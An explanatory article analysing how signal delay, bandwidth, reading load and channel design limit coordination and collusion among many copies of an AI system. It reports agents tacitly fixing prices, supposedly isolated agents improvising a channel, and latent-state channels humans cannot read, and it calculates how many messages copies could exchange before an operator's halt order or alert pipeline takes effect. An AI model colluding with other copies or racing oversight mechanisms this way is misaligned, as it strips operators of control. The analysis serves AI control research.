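# How far communication limits constrain coordination and collusion among many copies of an AI system

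## What does coordinated action by many copies require?

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model many times in parallel, and each running instance is a *copy*. Copies cost little compared with training, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Many copies now work as *agents*, meaning they use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps instead of answering a single question.

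Limits on communication could make it harder for many copies of an AI system to act together against their operators' wishes. Messages take time to arrive and sometimes get lost, channels have limited bandwidth, and operators can monitor or close them. How much these limits matter depends on what the copies would need to tell each other, which varies considerably with the kind of joint action.

### What copies share

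Copies of one model share its weights, and so share everything it learned in training, including knowledge, habits, and a tendency toward certain names and solutions. They often share a prompt as well. They do not share *context*, the text and tool results available to a particular copy. If one copy opens a file, the other copies don't have its contents until something passes them on.

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. The main copy can hand a side task to a "subagent", which by default is another copy of the same model. The subagent's context starts with a description of the task and usually the project's standing instructions, but not the conversation so far or the files the main copy has already read. The exception is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation up to the point where it splits off. Copies can also start at different times.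 Even two copies with the same context may answer differently, because a model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw.

Copies of the same model often answer alike. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, underlying model and scaffolding (the software around the model that supplies tools and prompts). In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". The copies should be most alike at launch. As they work, they read different pages and get different results from their tools, so each accumulates information that the others lack.

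Further training can also make copies less alike. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull over to the right) and another on rules they describe as Indian (pull over to the left). Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the unmodified model. They were no longer strictly copies of each other, and they had lost whatever common habit the original weights gave them.

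### Coordination, collusion and channels

*Coordination* means choosing actions that fit together. *Collusion* is coordination that the people responsible for the system do not want, following Hammond and colleagues, who define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". Their definition is wider than the usual one in law and economics, where collusion tends to mean secret cooperation at a third party's expense. It doesn't require intent, which would be hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm, and it includes systems that never had a reason to compete and share an aim that their operators reject.

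The same behaviour can therefore count as coordination or collusion, depending on who wanted it. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in open-source software. The agents specialised in different kinds of flaw, which was welcome. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents played rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication between them, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

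That board was a *channel*, meaning anything that one copy can change and another can observe, whether or not anyone intended it for messages. A shared folder is a channel, and so is the load on a server. Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues suspect that this distinction may not hold for AI agents. One possible reason is that a price list can also be used to send signals. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) is about agents coordinating through a shared memory that nobody presented to them as a channel. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents organised themselves over a channel they had improvised.

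The quality of a channel depends on its *bandwidth*, the number of bits it carries per second, and its *latency*, the delay between sending a message and its arrival. A channel can do well on one and badly on the other. A courier with a suitcase of hard drives delivers a huge amount of data after a long delay, while a signal lamp sends a few bits almost instantly. A group with a common goal can fail to coordinate because its members have more to convey than the channel can carry in time, or because they must decide before a message arrives.

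### Meeting at an address

Suppose ten copies must all post to the same web page, and any of four addresses would work equally well. Or suppose they have a list of ten tasks and each must take a different one. In both cases every copy has the same goal, so none has a motive to cheat, but they can still fail by choosing different addresses or the same task.

In the simplest version of the meeting problem, two copies each choose between two addresses, A and B. Each copy scores 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't.

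| | Copy 2 goes to A | Copy 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 goes to A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Copy 1 goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only its own choice. Here, both copies going to A is one equilibrium, and both going to B is another. In a third, each copy chooses by tossing a fair coin, and they meet half the time.

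The payoffs don't favour A over B, and choosing by coin toss works much worse in larger groups. Ten copies that each choose independently and at random among four addresses will all pick the same one about once in 262,000 attempts. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses equilibria of this kind, in which players randomise independently, as the baseline for copies that cannot communicate. In one of its games, randomising independently earns each player 1.2 on average, while if both choose the same option, one earns 3 and the other 2. If copies beat the baseline without communicating, something other than messages is coordinating their choices.

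If the copies can communicate, the meeting problem almost disappears. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with the same preferences can let one of them announce its choice and have the rest follow, since none of them has an incentive to lie or deviate. Naming one of four addresses takes only two bits. But the copies must already agree on who leads and what the bits mean, which is harder than it sounds.

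Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a small game to isolate the difficulty of communicating without an agreed code. A player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a lamp on or off without losing points. Bob sees only the lamp and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well as codes, but Bob guesses wrong if he and Alice use different ones. In one round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, turned the lamp on to mean cat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean dog, so the pair lost 10 points even though Bob saw the signal correctly. A pair with no prior code does best if Alice gives up 5 points to remove the wall between Bob and the animal, because Bob can then see the answer and the pair is certain to net 5 points.

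### Four kinds of joint action

Messages, timing and prior agreement can partly substitute for one another, and a result from the theory of distributed computing helps to work out which of them a given task needs. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that if a condition must hold whenever an agent acts, the agent must *know* that it holds before acting. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers in credit has to turn away even those customers when it is cut off from the bank, because its own records don't show who is in credit. An agent "knows" something in this sense if its local information rules out the alternative, which doesn't require a mind. For a copy of an AI system, local information is its weights plus its context.

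Applied to the ten copies, the principle gives roughly this:

| Joint action | Example | Messages | Timing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the same thing | All go to one address | None, if training or the prompt singles one out | Loose | Which address |
| Dividing roles | Each takes a different task | None, if each copy has its own number; otherwise enough to claim tasks | Claims must arrive before work starts | A rule for who takes what |
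| Acting at the same moment | All post at once | None for a time fixed in advance; otherwise a signal to everyone | Tight | Common knowledge of the plan |
| Adapting to news | An address fails and one copy notices | The news must reach every copy it affects | Latency sets how long the group is out of step | What to do when such news comes |

Doing the same thing requires the least communication of these. Eighteen of the 30 agents chose "mvp-game-loop" without needing any messages, and they would have met if their task had been to meet at a branch. People do something similar with focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each person to expect the others to pick them.

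The same likeness becomes a handicap when the copies have to divide roles. If ten copies share a list of ten tasks and each reasons that it should take the first, they complete only one task. Choosing at random helps, but they then cover 6.5 of the tasks on average, and all ten only about once in 2,750 attempts. The copies need some difference to work from, and computer scientists call finding one *symmetry breaking*. Sinishaw and colleagues make this point about pairs of identical models, which have the same information and no player numbers to determine who does what. An operator can supply the difference very easily. A copy whose prompt includes "you are number seven" can take task seven, and the copies don't need to exchange any messages after launch.

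Copies can easily act at the same moment if their prompts include the instruction "post at noon" and their clocks agree. This becomes hard when the moment depends on an event whose timing nobody could predict and news of the event travels over an unreliable channel. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, analysed two generals who must attack together or not at all. They proved that whenever the generals attack, the attack is *common knowledge*, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Moses extends the result to simultaneous action in general. Acting in a fixed order requires less knowledge. The second copy must know that the first has acted, and therefore that the first knew whatever it needed to know, but no further levels of such knowledge are needed.

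Shared training helps least with new information. If the agreed address goes down and only copy three notices, the other nine could not have learned this from their weights, and if copy three moves to the backup address alone, the copies will no longer be using the same one. The others must either be told about the fault or discover it themselves. Good clocks can reduce the number of messages needed. In one of Moses's examples, every message takes one tick to arrive and agents pass on only values larger than any they have already sent, so after enough ticks of silence the receiver knows that no larger value is coming. Ten copies with a rule to report any fault within a minute could likewise take a minute of silence to mean that no copy has found a fault, provided the line is reliable and they can distinguish a crashed copy from one with nothing to report.

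### The dispute over shared training

Researchers disagree about how much of this coordination copies can achieve through similarity. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), argues that designers can make collusion among even superintelligent systems fragile or effectively impossible. He lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few actors, similar actors, free communication and repeated decisions that everyone can observe. Large numbers, diverse actors, narrow channels and one-off decisions make it harder, especially where a single defector can ruin the scheme. By these criteria, the number of actors in a group of ten thousand copies of one model would hinder collusion, but their similarity would help it. Drexler's designs avoid this problem by using different systems with opposed objectives. Limits on communication are one part of his case, and he does not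 claim that they would be enough to prevent many identical copies from colluding.

Others think that sufficiently capable systems would hardly need communication channels. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about probability distributions over it, and that a group of them could probably behave as a single agent. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* proposes that superintelligent systems would converge on the same best methods of reasoning, so each could predict the others by looking at its own conclusions. An older version of this idea concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe how a player facing a near-duplicate might reason that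 the other will probably make the same choice, and so expect cooperation if it cooperates itself.

Convergence of this kind is a conjecture for AI systems built by different companies. The argument is much stronger for copies of one model because they have the same weights, but it doesn't account for differences in their contexts. A copy may be able to work out what another copy would do in a given situation without knowing which situation that copy is in. That is enough for them to meet at an address. When two copies need to split a list of tasks, however, confidently predicting that the other will pick the same task doesn't help unless something distinguishes them. And if only copy three has seen a fault, the other nine can at best have a policy ready, and they cannot know when to use it until some trace of the fault reaches them.

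## Does signal delay stop distant copies from acting as one?

When copy three finds that the agreed address has failed, the other nine cannot learn of it sooner than light could carry the message. Messages between data centres usually travel through glass fibre. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021) divides the speed of light in a vacuum by the refractive index of a common long-distance fibre, 1.4675, and gets 204,288 km per second. That is roughly 200,000 km per second, or one kilometre every 5 microseconds.

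Suppose 10,000 km of cable joins two data centres. Signals travel through the cable at about 200,000 km per second, so a message takes 50 milliseconds (ms) to cross and a reply takes another 50 ms. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second could write ten during the 100 ms round trip, or roughly one short sentence. At 1,000 tokens a second, it could write a hundred, which is a paragraph. Better equipment can't shorten the delay much, because even a signal travelling in a straight line through a vacuum would take 33 ms each way.

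### Measured delays

Real networks are slower than the physical minimum, mostly because cables rarely take the shortest route. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) found that the median "ping", a test message that the far end returns at once, took 3.2 times as long as light would need in a vacuum over the shortest path. The slower speed of light in glass explains only a factor of 1.5. Delays on direct fibre links are much closer to the minimum. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) examined such links in ESnet, an American research network, and the delay on the worst of them, between Sacramento and Sunnyvale, was only 22% over the minimum.

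São Paulo and London are 9,514 km apart by the shortest path, close to the distance in the worked example, so the minimum round trip in fibre is 93 ms. In June 2025, Microsoft measured a median round trip of 180 ms between its Brazil South and UK South data-centre regions, near those cities. One of the longest round trips in Microsoft's tables, between South Africa and New Zealand, took 393 ms. Network delay should therefore add less than half a second when one copy sends a message to another on the opposite side of the world and gets a reply.

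Generation speeds vary more than network delays do. Joyce Er of the chip company Cerebras reported in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (August 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on the company's hardware, 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5. That puts Fable 5 at about 70 tokens a second. The table combines these two speeds with average round-trip times for October 2026 from Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics*.

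| Route | Round trip | Tokens written meanwhile at 70 a second | At 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Europe | 14 ms | 1 | 11 |
| London–New York | 70 ms | 5 | 53 |
| Across the Pacific | 112 ms | 8 | 84 |
| Singapore–United States | 169 ms | 12 | 127 |
| New Zealand–Britain | 294 ms | 21 | 220 |
| Satellite link within North America | 667 ms | 47 | 500 |

### Reading and thinking time

A copy that receives a message has to read it before it can respond, and reading often takes longer than sending the message over the network. *Streaming TTFT Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026) measured 290 ms between sending a request to Google's Gemini 4 Argon and seeing the first token. The lowest figure in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was 350 ms in July 2026. Both times are longer than most of the round trips in the table.

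A copy that receives a message also needs time to think and write a reply. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds to start, reasons for 500 tokens and writes a 100-token reply. At 70 tokens a second, this takes almost nine seconds, and sending the reply over 10,000 km of cable adds about half a percent. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 1.1 seconds, and the cable adds between 4 and 5 percent. These assumptions are modest, since a copy working on a hard problem may reason for thousands of tokens and then wait for a tool to finish. Moving copies from opposite sides of the world into the same building would therefore hardly speed up coordination that depends on writing to each other.

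Network delay can account for nearly all the time an exchange takes if no model has to run between messages. An agent can write an ordinary program and leave it running at each end, and the programs may need only microseconds to compute each reply. A procedure that needs 10,000 round trips in sequence would still take 1,000 seconds over the long cable, or almost 17 minutes, however fast the computers are.

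### Faster thinking makes distance matter more

Generation speeds will probably keep rising, while a signal will still take 50 ms to travel through the cable. Anders Sandberg has explored what this means for very large and fast minds, beginning with *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), which discusses "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet. His later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* focuses on the ratio of the transmission delay, L, to the time, t, that one local processing step takes. L/t is between 0.1 and 10 in a human brain and about 0.3 in a microprocessor. If the parts of a system must stay in step, the ratio cannot rise far above 1.

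That requirement limits the system's size. Light takes 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R, where c is the speed of light, so R must be less than tc/2 for a signal to cross within one step of length t. The limit is half as large if an answer has to come back. For nanosecond steps, the maximum radius is a matter of centimetres. A system the size of the Earth could manage about 25 steps a second. In a 2012 mailing-list message, *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, Sandberg gave 300 km as the maximum radius that light-speed delays allow for a human-type mind. If the steps are ten times faster, the maximum radius is ten times smaller.

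The economist Robin Hanson applies similar reasoning to "ems", hypothetical software emulations of human brains. He writes in *The Age of Em* that fast ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, an em running a thousand times faster reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light in fibre travels 20 km in that time. A signal takes 70 ms to travel from London to New York and back, which such an em would experience as a wait of more than a minute.

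How far this applies to copies of a language model depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one token, the limits are already tight. In the time a model takes to generate one token, light in fibre travels about 2,900 km if the model runs at 70 tokens a second, and about 270 km if it runs at 750. A single copy is therefore best kept in one place. If its layers were split between two data centres, every token would have to pass through both halves before the model could start on the next, and the 10,000 km cable would limit the copy to ten tokens a second.

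Separate copies naturally coordinate once per turn of reading, reasoning and replying, and don't need to synchronize after every token. With nine-second turns, the ratio of signal delay to turn time (L/t) is about 0.006. Models would have to become well over a hundred times faster than 70 tokens a second, with start-up times shrinking to match, before the signal delay was as long as a turn.

Sandberg's essay also includes a counterargument, that size limits only the part of a system that must stay synchronised. Designers can split a larger system into a hierarchy of subsystems, each synchronised internally, that exchange messages on a slower timescale. Groups of copies would fit this arrangement easily because each copy is already self-contained, with its own context. A thousand copies in one building could work closely together and send a summary overseas once a minute, and the signal would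 cross in less than a thousandth of that minute.

The drawback of the hierarchy is that each site works from outdated information about the other between summaries, so the two may duplicate work or make conflicting decisions. Keith Henson raises a similar worry in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, arguing that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it does not yet know the current situation. He also asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller units, and recalls that Magellan's expedition was out of touch for three years. Whether a group of copies would break up depends less on the length of the delay than on how much happens during it, and 2026 models do little during a 50 ms delay on Earth.

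### The race against a halt order

If copies were colluding, the relevant comparison would be between the time they need to respond to each other and the time their operators need to stop them. The 2016 Philosophical Disquisitions podcast episode *Anders Sandberg on the Ethics of Time Compression in Computing* discusses speed mismatches and loss of control, along with automated trading and flash crashes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system covers all the company's research jobs in which a model generates output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, engineers built it to keep working when other systems fail, and it stops model output if it goes down itself.

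A signal could make 350 round trips over the 10,000 km cable in 35 seconds, but the copies also need time to think. With the turns described earlier, two copies could exchange about four messages in those 35 seconds at 70 tokens a second, or about thirty at 750. Four messages are enough to report a fault, propose a backup address and confirm it. Distance alone would keep a warning from arriving within 35 seconds only if the copies were more than 10 million km apart, about 27 times the distance to the Moon.

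The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If every stage took its full time, a little over an hour would pass before the output stopped. Two copies at 70 tokens a second could exchange about 400 messages in that time.

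An automatic halt could be far quicker, and it could arrive after the message as long as it reached the receiving copy before that copy acted. At 2026 speeds this gives the operator between a third of a second and several seconds. Most of that is the time the copy takes to process the message, and very little is transmission time over the cable. Operators could also add a delay by holding messages between data centres until a monitor had checked them, though this would slow down legitimate work too.

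### What delay limits

Distance doesn't affect coordination among copies that need no messages after launch, such as copies that meet at an obvious address or all post at noon. If copies claim tasks from a shared list on the far side of the world, each claim requires one round trip. For a copy that takes a new task every ten minutes, a delay of 100 ms is one part in 6,000 of its working time.

Delay sets a minimum time for distant copies to react jointly to an unforeseen event. If the event happens at one end of the 10,000 km cable, nothing at the other end can respond for 50 ms. The nearer copy can wait so that both act together, but then they react 50 ms after the event. Waiting works only if the copies know how long the message will take, and uncertainty about delivery times is a separate obstacle to common knowledge.

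Fifty milliseconds is a long time in financial markets, where automated traders can respond in microseconds. By Verizon's figures, a price change in New York takes about 35 ms to reach London, and a trader in New York could act on it thousands of times before then. Two copies could agree on a trading strategy in advance and leave programs to carry it out at each exchange, but the London program could not react to New York prices as quickly as a rival in New York.

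Between planets, delay limits ordinary conversation too. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. Even at the closest approach, a copy on Earth writing 70 tokens a second would produce about 25,000 tokens, the length of a short book, before it could receive an answer from Mars. Copies on the two planets could follow a plan made in advance, and each group could adapt to events near it, but the two groups could not revise the plan together in time to respond to events that were over in a few minutes.

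## How much information must copies exchange, and how much can they?

Each extra bit doubles the number of options a message can distinguish, so picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The message stays the same length even if each plan runs to a hundred pages, as long as every copy already has the plans in the same order.

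To share a private discovery, a copy must send as many bits as the discovery contains, less whatever the receivers could have predicted for themselves. Suppose one copy has found a password of 16 random characters from an alphabet of 64. Nothing in the other copies' weights helps them guess it, so the first copy must send all 96 bits.

The largest thing a copy might want to send is the model's weights. *FengHuang* (2025) puts the size of a model with 671 billion parameters at more than 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and about half that at 8 bits. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is therefore a realistic size for a weights file.

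The time these messages take depends on whether a copy writes them itself or has software send them. The table compares a copy that writes 100 tokens a second with a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, and it leaves out signal delay.

| What the copy sends | Bits | Written out as tokens | Sent as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan out of a million | 20 | 0.02 seconds | Under a microsecond |
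| The random password | 96 | 0.06 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| A context of 128,000 tokens | 2.25 million | 21 minutes | 0.2 milliseconds |
| A one-terabyte weights file | 8 trillion | 144 years | 13 minutes |

The token column is calculated from the size of the vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Choosing one of about 200,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits. At 100 tokens a second, that is at most 1,760 bits a second, slower than many telephone modems of the 1980s. Ordinary prose conveys much less because a reader can guess many of the words, such as "America" after "the United States of".

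This limit applies only to what the model writes. If an agent has a command line, access to the weights file and a fast connection, it can write a short copy command, and the file then moves at the speed of the link instead of taking 144 years.

### Sending internal states

Copies could also skip text and exchange hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model after each layer of processing. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such methods, puts the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits, over 2,000 times that of a token. Text also omits the alternatives a model gave some weight to before picking each token, which is partly why *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes sending internal activations.

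A receiver can use less information than the raw capacity suggests, though perhaps the gap is smaller than one would expect. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens. In its experiments, models recovered up to 1,568 tokens from one vector. But the researchers had to train the vectors to hold particular texts, which a copy does not do in ordinary conversation.

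Most of the recent work transfers the *key-value cache*, the stored results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes in Llama-3.1 405B. These are 32,000 and 235,000 times the 17.6 bits of the token itself. For a context of 128,000 tokens, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives cache sizes of 66.1 gigabytes for the Llama model and 8.8 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V2.

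For copies of one model, almost none of that extra volume is new information, because a copy with the same weights can rebuild the cache from the text, apart from small rounding differences. The 128,000 tokens fit in about 280 kilobytes. Sending the Llama cache over the 10-gigabit link would take 53 seconds, so it could be quicker to send the text and have the receiver reprocess it. Transferring the cache saves computing time, and sometimes the time the sender would have spent writing a summary.

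The savings can still be worthwhile. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), pairs of different models that exchanged caches were about 3 to 5 percent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and 2.5 times as fast. Copies can share caches directly, without the trained converter that different models need (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026). *Think Before You Speak* (2026) extends direct transfer to some sibling models whose caches have the same shape, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) shrinks the message by compressing the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size block.

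All of this requires access to the model's internals. An agent that can only read text and call tools can't export its own cache, so the operator would normally have to build the channel. Liu also notes that people cannot read what passes through it, which matters for monitoring.

### How few bits can settle a question?

Sometimes copies need only the answer to a question about their combined information, and finding it may take far fewer bits of communication than sharing all the information. Andrew Yao's *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979) introduced a way to measure how many bits are needed. Two parties each hold part of the input and exchange bits according to an agreed procedure. The *communication complexity* of the question is the number of bits that the best procedure needs in the worst case, no matter how much computation each party does on its own.

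Suppose two copies each have a one-terabyte file and want to know whether the files are identical. If the procedure leaves nothing to chance and must never be wrong, they can do no better than send the whole file, all 8 trillion bits of it. If they accept a tiny risk of error and can both see the same random numbers, 20 bits will do:

1. The copies use the random numbers to pick the same random set of positions in their files, including each position with probability one half.
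2. Each copy checks whether it has an odd or even number of ones at those positions, and the first copy sends its answer as a single bit.
3. They repeat this with fresh random positions, 20 times in all.

Two copies that share random numbers can test whether their files are identical by comparing answers to 20 random checks. Identical files always give matching answers. If the files differ anywhere, each check has a one-in-two chance of giving different answers, so the chance that all 20 miss the difference is about one in a million. Without shared random numbers, the copies must exchange somewhat more, but *Quantum Computing* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains that the number of bits still grows only with the logarithm of the file's length, which is about 43 for a terabyte.

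Some questions require much more communication. Suppose two copies have each marked which of a million files they have examined, and they want to know whether any file appears on both lists. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), call this problem *disjointness* and treat it as the standard example of a hard one. In the worst case, solving it takes a number of bits proportional to the number of files, even with shared randomness. A copy would need at least nine minutes to write a million bits as tokens. The copies can avoid the question by dividing up the files before they start.

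### How few bits can coordinate actions?

*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) examines how much communication a group needs for its members' actions to fit together in a given pattern, with dividing up work as the central example. If the members are free to choose all their actions and share a source of randomness, such as a time stamp, they need no communication, because they can agree beforehand on how to turn the random number into a joint plan.

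Copies must communicate when something outside the group fixes one copy's action. Suppose there are k tasks, copy one is randomly assigned one of them, and copy two must take a different one. Copy two only needs to avoid copy one's task, not identify it, so copy one can send less than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten tasks. Cuff and colleagues prove that log₂(k/(k−1)) bits per assignment are necessary and sufficient. That is 1 bit for two tasks, 0.15 bits for ten, and about 0.0014 bits for a thousand.

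A fraction of a bit makes sense only as an average. Copy one must see a long series of assignments in advance and encode them together, so that 100 assignments with ten tasks each require about 15 bits in total. One bit is enough for a single assignment, because copy two takes task two unless copy one tells it to take task one.

The shape of the network matters more in larger groups. Suppose 1,200 copies must divide 1,200 tasks, one each, and the first copy's task is assigned at random. If each copy can talk only to the next one in a chain, the messages add up to about 1,700 bits. If the first copy can reach all the others directly, about 12 bits are enough on average, which is few enough to fit in a single token. Every other copy has a default task, so the first copy only has to alert the one whose default it has taken, and that copy switches to the spare task.

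These figures assume that the copies already share a numbered task list and a rule for the defaults. If they do, even a badly throttled channel could carry the messages. At one bit a minute, a channel would transmit a choice among a million plans in 20 minutes.

### Reading becomes the bottleneck

In a large group, reading limits communication more than writing does. Writing a message takes the same effort whether one copy reads it or a thousand do, but each reader has to process it separately.

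Among 1,200 agents there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. Suppose each agent broadcasts one 100-token message to all the others every hour. At 100 tokens a second, writing the message takes about a second. But each agent would also receive 1,199 messages, or 119,900 tokens, which would nearly fill a 128,000-token context in the first hour, before the agent read anything for its own task. Each hour, the group would write 120,000 tokens and read about 144 million.

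Choi and Jung (2026), in *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning*, measured the same effect with 100 agents proposing new crystal structures. Each agent read the reports of all 99 others in one version, and only those from its own group of five in the other. Over two rounds, full exchange took 19,800 deliveries and an average of 275,011 input tokens per response, compared with 800 deliveries and 10,645 tokens in the small groups. The agents wrote similar amounts in both versions, and with full exchange their own writing made up less than 1 percent of the tokens in the discussion.

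The reduction over the whole project was smaller, a factor of 1.9 instead of 22, because the agents in both versions also used tokens on later research. But the reduction in discussion grows with the number of agents, since doubling that number roughly quadruples the deliveries under full exchange and only doubles them when the groups stay at five.

A shared board reduces the number of messages an agent has to send, since everyone can see a single post. It reduces reading only if agents read selectively, for instance by scanning five-token headlines and opening ten posts. In a tree of coordinators, each coordinator reads reports from about ten agents and passes one summary upward, and the top coordinator's summary then goes back down to everyone. For 1,200 agents, this takes 133 additional coordinators. The table assumes that every report, post and summary is 100 tokens long.

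| Arrangement | Most that any one copy reads per hour | Read by the whole group per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all messages | 119,900 tokens | 144 million tokens |
| Shared board, reading everything | 119,900 tokens | 144 million tokens |
| Shared board, headlines and ten posts | 7,000 tokens | 8.4 million tokens |
| Tree of coordinators | 1,200 tokens | 270,000 tokens |

The tree requires over 500 times less communication than full exchange because it discards most of the information. The agents write 120,000 tokens, and the final summary has room for 100. That is enough for "the address has failed, use the second one", but far too little for 1,200 unrelated discoveries. A coordinator may also drop a detail that only one distant agent would have recognised as important. On a board, that agent could still find the detail if the headline indicated that it was there. Sparse networks can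 also make agreement harder. In tests with up to 100 agents, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found consistent consensus only when every agent could talk to every other.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) includes a simple model of how much working time this communication takes up. Each channel uses a fraction c of an agent's time. In a fully connected group of n agents, each agent has n − 1 channels, which leaves a fraction 1 − c(n − 1) of its time for work. If c is 0.1 percent, the group's total working time peaks at about 500 agents, who spend half their time communicating, and reaches zero at 1,001. A group of 1,200 would have time for work only if each channel took less than three seconds an hour. In a tree, the average agent has just under two channels whatever the size of the group, so it keeps 99.8 percent of its time for work, although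 coordinators keep less.

In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, separate groups of agents tried different approaches. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to company figures quoted by Simon Willison. That is roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents did most of their work without writing to each other.

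### Two scaling laws

Even free and instant communication would not make 1,200 copies 1,200 times as fast as one. Some steps of a job have to happen in sequence, such as choosing a design before building the parts. *Amdahl's law* gives the greatest possible speed-up for p workers if a fraction σ of the job is sequential:

speed-up = p / (1 + σ(p − 1))

If a job would take one copy 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are work that must be done in sequence, the job takes at least 5 hours however many copies share it. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speed-up to 20. A hundred copies achieve a speed-up of 16.8, and 1,200 copies achieve only 19.7. If half the job is sequential, the limit is 2. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that the law also gave an upper bound on the speed-up for teams of up to five language-model agents, and that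 most teams fell short of it.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size whose remaining work divides evenly, and it leaves out the cost of coordination. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, sets out a *universal scalability law* that adds this cost:

speed-up = p / (1 + σ(p − 1) + κp(p − 1))

The new term grows roughly with the square of the group's size, as the number of pairs does. It represents the work of keeping every member's information consistent, and κ sets how time-consuming that is. In the 100-hour job, with a κ of 0.0001, the term adds 36 seconds to the finishing time for every additional copy, or about 12 hours with 1,200 copies.

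| Copies | Speed-up by Amdahl's law (σ = 0.05) | With coordination cost (κ = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,200 | 19.7 | 5.9 |

Gunther's formula peaks at p = √((1 − σ)/κ), which here is about 97 copies. Beyond that, each new copy slows the group down, and 1,200 copies finish slightly later than eight would. If coordination took a hundredth of the time, the peak would move to about 975 copies.

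The values of σ and κ in this example are invented. For a real group, they would have to be estimated from measurements, and they would depend on how the group was organised. The squared term fits a group in which every copy must keep up with every other. Organising the copies in a tree, or having them read a shared board selectively, avoids most of that overhead, so the peak is more a limit on this way of organising a group than on the number of copies.

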